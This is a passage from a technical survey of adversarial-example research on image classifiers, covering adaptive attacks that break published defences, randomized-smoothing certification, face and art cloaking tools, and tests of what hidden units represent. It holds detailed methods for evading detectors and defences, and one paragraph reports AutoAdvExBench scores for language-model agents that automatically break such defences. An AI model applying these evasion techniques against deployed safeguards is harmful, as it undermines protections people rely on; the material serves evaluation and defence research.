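The Xiao defence, called k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations survive, so the output jumps. Its designers intended these jumps to make gradients useless. As a black-box test, they used adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the network, but transfer attacks of the time usually succeeded on fewer than half of images, so withstanding them could not support a claim of 50% accuracy.

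Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 and found that the loss fluctuated wildly and did not reliably rise. They then plotted the network's output along a line through an image and saw flat steps. The gradient on each flat step was correct, but only over a tiny distance. So they estimated the average slope over a wider area around each point, using 20,000 random perturbations each time. With 100 steps, this attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had reduced the accuracy of a somewhat different version to 18.50%.

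Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences, all accepted at major machine-learning conferences. Using existing techniques, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence and left most no more accurate under attack than an undefended network. Almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, which had been rare in 2017, but many had reused an attack designed for a different defence.

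No single attack would have worked against all thirteen. The successful ones did have a few things in common:

- They were simpler than the attacks in the original papers, and as close as possible to plain gradient descent.
- They included every processing step that affects the answer, or concentrated on the one component that the defence really depended on.
- They used a loss whose increase really does bring the attack closer to success. With a badly chosen loss, even a perfect optimiser can fail.
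- They switched to black-box methods when gradients were poor.

An evaluation is more convincing if it explains why existing attacks might fail on the defence and describes what the evaluators tried in response. Combined defences also need this testing. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak defences, including several detectors, were not much harder to defeat than their individual parts.

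*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, which is meant to remove any perturbation. One compression model, Hyperprior, had masked gradients, and its accuracy collapsed under adaptive attacks. Models that produced more realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy. The paper also found that, on one of these models, attacks using the true gradients were the most effective or close to it, as one would expect without masking. At an epsilon of 16/255, however, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, so the evidence against masking is weaker at that budget.

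Evaluators can miscalculate the gradients when they test defences that purify images with a diffusion model. *Auto-ART* describes work showing that several such evaluations used incorrect gradients, and a tool called DiffBreak that computes them correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAdvExBench tests how well language models can carry out such attacks. Each language model is given the code of a defence and succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. In March 2025 the best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 21% of 51 real-world implementations. It often got stuck on masked gradients. In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for an ensemble of agents. The benchmark's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of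 Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 2025 scores are too old to indicate what current models can do.

### Certified defences

Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is occasionally close to the upper bound from attacks. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, the proven lower bound was 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so no attack within the same threat model can reduce accuracy by more than a further 0.64 points.

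Proofs of this kind are difficult for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the difficulty by certifying a different classifier built from the network. Given a network that outputs the label $F(x)$, the smoothed classifier $g$ answers with the label that $F$ gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

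$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\left(F(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every colour value. Suppose that $F$ gives the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

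Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If nothing is known about the other classes, $p_B$ is set to its largest possible value, $1-p_A$, and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Suppose the noise level is 0.25 and the top-class probability is at least 0.99. On the normal curve, 99% of the area lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58.

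The proof considers the worst network that fits the known probabilities. Moving the image by $\delta$ also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap. The network most vulnerable to that move has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that network, the probability of the original class after the move is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

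In the example, a perturbation of length 0.29 leaves the original class with at least 88%, while one of length 0.58 can reduce it to 50%, at which point another class could overtake it. The argument assumes nothing about the network's architecture, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

In practice, nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each image and computing a lower bound with 99.9% confidence, so there is up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. If 99,100 of the copies are classified as "dog", the bound is just over 0.99. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius at a noise level of 0.25 cannot be much above 0.95.

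Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but the classifier must abstain when the vote is too close. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images. An attacker can often make it abstain by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that makes the vote almost even.

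The noise also lowers accuracy. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, and the network has to be trained on images with that much noise to classify them at all. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. With the best noise level for a radius of 3, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy was 12%. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, because the guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same, and a wrong answer can also have a large certified radius. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

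A certified radius of 0.58 covers much less than the usual L-infinity budget. A perturbation that changes every value of an ImageNet photograph by 4/255 has an L2 length of about 6.1, more than ten times the certified radius. A perturbation of length 0.58, spread evenly over the photograph, changes each value by less than half a brightness step. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes. The Gaussian version gives no guarantee against stickers, rotations or any other change whose L2 length exceeds the radius.

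## Defences that act through hidden activations

A perturbation too faint to see can change the label only if it has a large effect somewhere between the pixels and the class scores. Adversarial training deals with that effect indirectly, by changing the weights until the label stays the same. Other defences act directly on the hidden layers and try to detect the effect, steer it into a recognisable pattern, or suppress it. Artists and private individuals have also used the effect, by altering pictures so that someone else's network forms a wrong representation of them.

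A detector rejects suspicious images and lets the network classify the rest. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary images it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags every image has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

### Units for eyes, noses and mouths

An adversarial photograph of one actor can make a face-recognition network name another, even though the eyes, nose and mouth have hardly changed. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* that the network must be relying on something other than the features people use. They built a detector, AmI, for VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network. AmI amplifies the units for the features people use, weakens other units, and checks whether the answer stays the same.

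They found the units for noses, for example, as follows:

1. Paste other people's noses into a photograph, and pick out the units in each layer whose activations change by more than the median.
2. Paste the original nose into other people's faces, and pick out the units whose activations change by no more than the median.
3. Keep the units that pass both tests, using ten photographs and a majority vote.

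The second test removes units that respond to the rest of the face as well as the nose. Each layer had between 64 and 4,096 units, and fewer than 20 per feature remained in any layer. The selected nose units carry information about noses, since a small classifier using only those units correctly detected whether a photograph contained a nose 98.5% of the time. The figure was 95.5% for a classifier using an entire layer of 4,096 units near the output.

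The detector runs each photograph through VGG-Face twice, once normally and once with altered activations. In the altered run, a face unit with activation $v$ grows to

$$v' = 1.15\,v + \left(1 - e^{-(v - v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\right) v,$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the minimum activation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the face units in that layer. Tao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 60, so a unit three standard deviations above the minimum grows by about 20%. Any other unit whose activation is above the face units' mean $\mu$ shrinks to

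$$v' = e^{-(v-\mu)/(100\sigma)}\, v,$$

which takes about 3% off a unit three standard deviations above the mean. The detector also trims the edges of some activation grids belonging to these other units and stretches what is left back to full size. If the two runs name different people, the detector flags the photograph.

Tao and colleagues tested seven attacks, five of them with two targets each, using 100 adversarial images per attack. The table averages their results over these twelve conditions. Feature squeezing, the competing method, compares the network's outputs before and after smoothing the image and reducing its colour depth.

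| Detector | Average detection rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| AmI | 94% | 9.91% |
| Only weakening the other units | 89% | 7.87% |
| Only strengthening the face units | 58% | 2.33% |
| AmI, with face units chosen by the first test alone | 95% | 20.41% |
| AmI, without the nose units | 93% | 27.41% |
| Feature squeezing | 55% | 23.32% |

A worse choice of face units hardly affected the detection rate and mainly caused the detector to flag more ordinary photographs. This suggests that many of the adversarial labels would have changed under almost any disturbance of the hidden layers, even one unrelated to facial features. Attacks that minimise the perturbation produce labels that change easily, because they stop just across the decision boundary. An attacker who pushes further across it gets a label that is harder to change.

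Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that the detector proposed by Tao and colleagues is not robust. Tao and colleagues had not stated a threat model, but told Carlini that they had meant an L-infinity budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Carlini made high-confidence adversarial images against the original network, ignoring the detector, and kept those that the altered network misclassified in the same way. This succeeded for every photograph, with a median of 25 attempts. The detection rate was 0%, lower than the detector's false-positive rate on ordinary photographs.

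Tao and colleagues may still have interpreted the units correctly despite this result, since an attacker can change the activation of a unit that reliably tracks noses. Amplifying such units helps only if they still indicate the right person after the perturbation, and in Carlini's images the amplified network made the same mistake as the original. A defence based on this kind of interpretation would need evidence that no permitted perturbation can change the units enough to cause a misidentification, and the units' responses to ordinary photographs do not provide it.

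Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, object that Carlini's test counted only images that the detector misses by definition, because both networks made the same mistake on them. They also found that the detector would have caught those images with a lower $\beta$. The first objection is weak, because an attacker can submit only the images that work.

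The second depends on how the lower setting affects the detector's performance. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) reports results that count more against the detector than against Carlini's argument. With $\beta$ at its published value of 60, the detector caught between 19% and 66% of adversarial images in six conditions for which Tao and colleagues had reported 85% to 98%. Ma and Ye could match the published rates only by choosing a different $\beta$ for each attack, from 8 to 19, but a defender does not know in advance which attack to expect. The results also varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network.

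Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the amplification. At $\beta = 5$, the unit in the earlier example grows by about 60% instead of 20%. Ma and Ye ran the detector at this setting on 6,705 images made with Carlini's code. It flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled VGG-Face, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 that VGG-Face had still labelled correctly. A detector that rejects 92% of correctly classified images would be useless in practice, even if it catches every image that fools the network.

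### Detectors based on density

Other detectors measure how unusual an image's representation is. Kernel density estimation, for example, compares the representation $\phi(x)$ with those of the $n$ training images in the class that the network has just chosen:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{s^2}\right).$$

Nearby training images add almost 1 to the sum and distant ones almost nothing, with $s$ setting how quickly the contribution falls with distance. A low total means that few images of that class have a similar representation, so the detector flags the image. Dong and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution instead. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the representation, which often differs between ordinary and adversarial images. Like AmI, these detectors can miss high-confidence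 adversarial images. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) notes that such images get past the dimensionality test. Pushing an image well into the wrong class may also bring its representation closer to those of ordinary images in that class, so that it no longer looks unusual.

### Trapdoors

Shan and colleagues tried to make adversarial representations predictable. They trained a deliberate weakness, called a trapdoor, into the network and made it easier for an attack to find than the network's natural weaknesses. An attack that follows the gradients should move towards the trapdoor and produce images that cause a recognisable pattern of activations.

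A trapdoor for class $t$ is a faint pattern that makes the network answer $t$ whenever it appears. Shan and colleagues used five squares of random noise, each 3 × 3 pixels, scattered over the image. They blended the noise $p$ into each affected colour value $x_i$ with a small weight $m$, such as 0.1:

$$x'_i = (1-m)\,x_i + m\,p_i .$$

A pixel value of 100 blended with a noise value of 250 becomes 115. Writing $x+\Delta_t$ for an image that contains the trapdoor for class $t$, the training algorithm minimises

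$$L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{t \neq y} L(x+\Delta_t,\, t),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the trapdoors count compared with ordinary classification. This is how an attacker would plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes a chosen error, except that here the network's owner plants it. Training took at most 50% longer than usual.

The owner then averages the representations of many images containing the trapdoor. This average, $S_t$, is the trapdoor's signature. When the network assigns a new image to class $t$, the detector computes the cosine similarity

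$$\cos(\phi(x), S_t) = \frac{\langle \phi(x), S_t\rangle}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|S_t\|},$$

which is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. It flags the image if the similarity is above a threshold, which the owner sets according to how many false positives are acceptable. Shan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces, using six attacks that included PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. With 5% false positives, it detected at least 94% of the adversarial images.

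Shan and colleagues also proved that if an image's representation is close enough to that of a trapdoored image, the network will very probably give it the trapdoor's label. As they acknowledge, the proof does not show that every adversarial image has such a representation. Planting a trapdoor adds new adversarial examples without removing the old ones, so an attacker who knows about the defence can look for the old ones.

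In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) attacked a version of the honeypot defence that Shan and colleagues had shared before publication. The detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks, and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack they tried, even when that attack had a perturbation budget 6.3 times larger.

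Carlini first used a standard adaptive attack that penalises both the correct label and similarity to the signature. This lowered the AUC to 0.46 within the original budget. Shan and colleagues had tried an attack of the same form without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. An improved version lowered the AUC to 0.02, meaning the detector almost always scored adversarial images as less suspicious than ordinary ones. With the threshold set to allow 10% false positives, it detected none of them. Carlini took two and a half hours to get from opening the code to the final result.

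Keeping the signature secret did not help much either. Shan and colleagues had assumed that attackers would not have the detector, and that the owner could replace the trapdoor if it leaked. But if ordinary attacks move towards the trapdoor, the images they produce reveal its signature, and Carlini could estimate it by averaging the images' representations. A trapdoor that catches ordinary attacks more reliably therefore also reveals more of its signature.

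Shan and colleagues responded by making the detector compare only a random subset of the activations. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) then tested this version on CIFAR-10 in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The detector still caught simple attacks very well. FGSM cut the network's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector had an AUC of 0.994 against this attack.

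When an image has to fool both a classifier and a detector, an attacker who adds the two goals into a single loss may use up the whole allowed perturbation on one of them. The image may then evade the detector but still be classified correctly, for instance. The stronger attack from Bryniarski and colleagues instead works on whichever goal the image does not yet meet, and adjusts each step so that it does not undo progress on the other. Shan and colleagues had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded with an epsilon of 0.01 and 5% false positives. The new attack succeeded on 100%, even though it had to produce a particular wrong label chosen at random. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

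The same method defeated three other published detectors. One of them, by Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network to tell ordinary from adversarial images by the activations in the first network's fully connected layers. Against all four defences, including the trapdoors, Bryniarski and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUC to below 0.5. A detector that reads hidden activations is still a function of the image, so an attacker with full access can use its gradients to evade it.

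### Suppressing activations

Some defences are designed to remove the perturbation's effect as it passes through the network, rather than to detect adversarial images. Xie and colleagues introduced feature denoising in 2019, after noticing that adversarial perturbations make a network's activation grids look noisy, with strong responses in irrelevant parts of the image. Their denoising blocks replace the activation at each position in a grid with a weighted average over other positions, giving more weight to those with similar activations. Each block then adds the original activations back in to preserve useful detail. The researchers train the whole network with PGD.

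The network classified 55.7% of ImageNet images correctly under a ten-step targeted attack, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier method. Most of that improvement came from large-scale adversarial training. The denoising blocks raised accuracy by only about three percentage points over the same network trained without them. That gain is progress if it holds under stronger attacks, but switching from PGD to AutoAttack often lowers a network's measured accuracy by as much.

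Bai and colleagues proposed channel suppression in 2021. Ordinary images of a given class activate some channels strongly and others hardly at all, while adversarial images activate them more evenly. The method attaches a small classifier to a hidden layer, learns from it which channels matter for each class, and scales every channel by its importance. During training, the correct label determines which class's importance values are used. At test time the correct label is unavailable, so the network relies on the small classifier's prediction. If an attack makes that prediction wrong, the network keeps the channels that support the wrong class and suppresses those that support the right one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* is a recent example of the same idea.

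MeanSparse needs no training at all. Its designers add it to a finished robust network, where it removes small variations of each channel's activations around their mean. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ now standing for the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images, it replaces an activation $a$ with

$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

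If a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, activations between 0.45 and 0.55 all become 0.5. An activation of 0.62 stays the same. The reasoning is that activations near the mean carry little information about the image but let an attacker make many small changes that add up. Setting them to the mean barely affects clean accuracy, and it raised the AutoAttack score of several leading networks.

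It also creates a range where the slope is zero, so gradient attacks receive no signal through any unit in that range. This is a form of shattered gradient, which an attacker can get around with BPDA. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists the results of such attacks on two networks, and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard lists the results for a third, all with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
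|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every case the adaptive attack removed the whole gain and left measured robustness slightly below its level without MeanSparse. The figures in the first column are also upper bounds, so a deficit of half a point does not prove that MeanSparse is harmful. But there is no longer any evidence that it helps these networks, and their remaining robustness comes from adversarial training.

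K-winners-take-all, another suppression method, has done much worse. A network using it had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack. RobustBench now lists 7.40% for the same network, after evaluators ran Square Attack 30 times and a gradient attack once.

A 2019 defence that trains a network to keep the hidden representations of different classes far apart also failed, with a clean accuracy of 89.16% and a robust accuracy of 0.28%. The training separates the representations of ordinary images, but a perturbation can still move an image's representation from one class's region to another's.

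### Cloaks against other people's networks

A cloak is a perturbation made by the person it is meant to protect. Someone who posts photographs online may not want a company to collect them to train a face-recognition system. *Fawkes* (2020) describes a tool that alters the photographs before posting, so that a network trained on them learns the wrong representation of that person's face. The company's system then fails to recognise the person in a new, unaltered photograph.

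The tool picks a photograph $x_T$ of someone whose face has a very different representation and solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x_T)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x+\delta) \le \rho .$$

Here $d$ measures how different the two photographs look to a person, and $\rho$ is the limit on that difference. This is close to a targeted attack, except that the target is a representation instead of a label. The user does not know which network the company will use, so the tool computes $\phi$ with a public network and relies on the effect transferring to the company's.

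In its designers' tests, Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, regardless of how a company trained its recognition system. The rate was still above 80% when the company also had some unaltered photographs of the same person, and it was 100% against commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++.

Those figures describe the systems of 2020. *Oriole* (2021) warned that Fawkes might be vulnerable to an opponent with white-box access, and presented a way to restore recognition by training on cloaked photographs. The same year, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised a more basic difficulty. Although the owner of a network can update its defences when a new attack appears, users cannot change the cloak on a photograph that others have already copied. A company can keep the old pictures until it has a better network or a way to remove the cloak, so the cloak has to withstand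 every technique developed later. They found that newer face-recognition networks already resisted cloaks made for older ones.

Artists face a similar problem with image generators. By training a generator further on a few dozen works by one artist, anyone can produce new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze* (2023) describes a cloak that makes the generator learn a different style. It first makes a copy of the artwork in another style $T$, such as a charcoal portrait redone as an oil painting, using an existing style-transfer program. Writing this copy as $\Omega(x,T)$, the tool solves

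$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(\Omega(x,T))\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x+\delta) \le \rho .$$

The copy shows the same subject as the original, so the perturbation can mainly alter the representation of style without changing what the picture appears to show. A person sees the charcoal portrait, but a generator trained on a set of such pictures produces something closer to oil painting.

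Artists helped evaluate Glaze's protection by judging whether the generator had copied the style. The Glaze paper reports protection success rates above 92% under normal conditions and above 85% against the countermeasures tested.

Later tests were much less favourable. In a study of Glaze and two similar tools, presented in 2025, Hönig and colleagues asked people to compare imitations made by models trained on protected and unprotected art. Simple processing with widely available software, such as upscaling the pictures, made the protection unreliable. Copyists needed no access to the cloaking tool and no particular expertise.

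In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster and colleagues instead trained a network to recognise the perturbations themselves. The network identified pictures protected by Nightshade, a related tool from the team behind Glaze, with 99.98% accuracy, and could then remove much of the perturbation. What it learned from one tool also applied to some others. A cloak has to push many pictures in a consistent direction to mislead a generator, and a detector can learn that pattern.

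## Testing what hidden units respond to

AmI described certain units in a face-recognition network as responding to noses because those units behaved as expected on ordinary photographs. Most names for hidden units rest on this kind of evidence. Adversarial images provide a harder test because they make the network's label differ from what the picture shows, whereas the two usually match on ordinary photographs. A unit that responds to bird heads should still respond when an attack makes the network label the bird a van.

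### How units get their names

Researchers usually name a unit after whatever its top images have in common. This is weak evidence, because Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random directions in activation space had just as much in common. Zhou and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2015. They asked people to label the 60 images that activated each unit most, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% showed the same object.

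Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces this judgement with a score. It uses Broden, a collection of images that come with labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they record where in the picture a lamp is as well as whether there is one. The method has four steps:

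1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for each concept.

The score is intersection over union (IoU). Write $M_k(x)$ for the region that unit $k$ marks in image $x$, and $A_c(x)$ for the region labelled with concept $c$. Then

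$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap A_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup A_c(x)|}.$$

The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit marks 0.5% of all pixels, a concept covers 2%, and the two overlap on 0.1%. The score is 0.1/(0.5 + 2 − 0.1), or about 0.042, so the unit gets the name even though four fifths of the area it marks lies outside the concept.

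Bau and colleagues used human raters to check the names their method gave to hidden units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In the fifth convolutional layer, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. Raters accepted the method's name for 71% of these and a name written by a person for 91%. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for simple patterns. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets a low score even if it responds consistently.

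Units in early layers mostly matched colours and textures, and units in later layers matched more objects and parts. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) removes the need for labelled images, so researchers can use any collection of pictures and any list of words.

### Misses and false alarms on ordinary images

A unit's name can be misleading even without an attack. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...?*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined an AlexNet unit whose top 60 images included 59 monarch butterflies. By the 2015 standard, it is a butterfly detector. But the network had correctly classified 1,241 monarchs, so the other 1,182 activated the unit less strongly than the top 60 images, and 72 of them did not activate it at all.

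Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in more of the other images. At the threshold that best balanced the two, more than 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. This partly reflects how rare monarchs were, at only 0.17% of the images. Even if a unit fired for every monarch and 5% of the other images, about 97% of the images it fired for would be false alarms. The monarchs the unit missed are a stronger reason to doubt its name.

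Gale and colleagues also looked at the units with the highest network dissection score for "bus" in three other networks. None of the three units met the 75% standard, and one had no buses among its top 60 images. They concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but conceded that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology.

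*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that matched aeroplanes in VGG-16, an existing convolutional network trained to recognise scenes. The network's training labels included "airfield" and "runway" but not "aeroplane". The researchers used this unit alone to separate ImageNet's airliners and warplanes from all its other classes, and achieved a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

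They also tested whether the network used such units by setting their activations to zero. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy across all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The names therefore give some information about how the network reaches its answers, even if few of the units would make good detectors by themselves.

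### Half a million disguised images

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, asked what happens inside a network when an attack changes its prediction. The hidden units might respond wrongly, or they might still respond to the right objects and the error might arise later, when the network combines their activations.

To find out, they attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 as an ensemble. For each image $x$ and target class $t$, they looked for the adversarial image $x'$ that minimises

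$$\lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} L_i(x', t),$$

where $L_i$ is the cross-entropy loss of network $i$ and $\lambda$ controls the penalty for large changes. The attack took 10 to 20 steps with the Adam optimiser and had no fixed epsilon.

Dong and colleagues made 500,000 adversarial images from the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, one for each of ten target classes per image. The targets were the classes to which the networks assigned the lowest probabilities, so an adversarial image usually looked nothing like its target class. None of the three networks classified more than 0.32% of the adversarial images correctly.

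For each unit, they then took the top 1% of each collection, 500 real images and 5,000 adversarial ones. Unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 was typical. Its top real images showed the heads of birds, while its top adversarial images showed all sorts of objects, most of which the attack had made the network classify as birds. Bird images that the attack had made the network classify as something else did not activate the unit strongly. Its activation therefore tracked the network's predicted class rather than the object in the image.

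### Scoring the units

One vivid unit could be an exception, so Dong and colleagues devised a score for how specific a unit's preferences are, called LC for "level and consistency". They reasoned that a colour or texture turns up in many classes, while an object or part turns up in only a few. Let $p_i$ be the share of a unit's top real images that belong to class $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{LC} = p^\top C\, p = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

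Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree by meaning, and $\sigma$ is 1. The score is the average similarity between two images drawn at random from the unit's top images. Similarity is 1 for images of the same class and falls to nearly 0 for images of distant classes.

A unit whose top images all belong to one class scores 1. If they are split evenly between two classes, the score is

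$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + 2\cdot\tfrac14\, c_{12} = \tfrac12\,(1 + c_{12}).$$

Two kinds of cat might be two steps apart, which gives $c_{12} = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and a score of about 0.57. A cat and a dog might be four steps apart, which gives $c_{12} = e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$ and a score of about 0.50, the same as for a cat and a volcano. The WordNet term was meant to give a higher score to units that respond to related classes, but it shrinks so quickly with distance that only very closely related classes raise the score noticeably.

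The number of classes therefore affects the score much more than how closely they are related. A unit that responded equally to ten unrelated classes would score 0.10, and one that responded to ten classes all two steps apart would score 0.22. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a perfect dog detector would score lower than a unit that responded to two unrelated objects.

People's judgements tended to agree with LC. Five volunteers each compared 2,000 random pairs of VGG-16 units, with nine top images per unit, and chose the unit that more consistently represented a higher-level concept. They agreed with LC on 83.65% to 88.6% of pairs. In one pair, a unit for birds scored 0.17 and a unit for yellow objects scored 0.05. The volunteers saw only real images, so the check supports LC as a ranking of how consistently units appear to represent such concepts in ordinary photographs,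 but it does not test how the units behave under attack.

For the attacked images, Dong and colleagues compared classes in two ways. Let $q$ be the distribution of a unit's top adversarial images over their original classes, meaning what they actually show, and $\tilde q$ their distribution over the target classes. Then

$$\mathrm{CS}_1 = \frac{p^\top C\, q}{\sqrt{p^\top C\, p}\,\sqrt{q^\top C\, q}}, \qquad \mathrm{CS}_2 = \frac{p^\top C\, \tilde q}{\sqrt{p^\top C\, p}\,\sqrt{\tilde q^\top C\, \tilde q}}.$$

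CS1 and CS2 are both cosine similarities. CS1 is near 1 if the adversarial images that most strongly activate a bird unit show the same birds as the real images that most strongly activate it. CS2 is near 1 if those adversarial images instead show other things that the network misclassifies as those birds.

In all three networks, CS1 fell and CS2 rose as LC increased. The more a unit looked like an object detector on real images, the more its responses to adversarial images depended on the target class. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units respond to patches that help to distinguish the classes they favour, and do not detect objects or parts.

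Some of the fall in CS1 comes from the way it is measured. A unit with low LC spreads its top images over many classes, and two broad distributions overlap considerably whatever the unit responds to. A unit with high LC has a narrow distribution, which a second distribution can easily fail to overlap. The same effect would lower CS2, but CS2 rose, so the rise in CS2 is better evidence than the fall in CS1.

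Depth may also contribute. Dong and colleagues pooled units from every convolutional layer. Object-like units are more common in the later layers, where a perturbation has passed through more of the network and the activations are closer to the output.

### Moving the whole representation

The same pattern appeared when Dong and colleagues looked at all the units in the last convolutional layer together. For an adversarial image with original class $y$ and target $t$, they computed

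$$r_1 = \frac{\bar d\left(\phi(x'), \Phi_y\right)}{\bar d\left(\Phi_y, \Phi_y\right)}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\bar d\left(\phi(x'), \Phi_t\right)}{\bar d\left(\Phi_y, \Phi_t\right)},$$

where $\Phi_y$ and $\Phi_t$ are the representations of real images in the two classes and $\bar d$ is the average distance. An image that still looked like an ordinary member of its own class would have a value of about 1 for both. The averages for $r_1$ were 1.07 in AlexNet, 1.26 in VGG-16 and 1.34 in ResNet-18, and for $r_2$ they were 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76. In VGG-16, in other words, a disguised image was 26% further from its own class than real members of that class are from one another, and 27% closer to the target class than they normally are.

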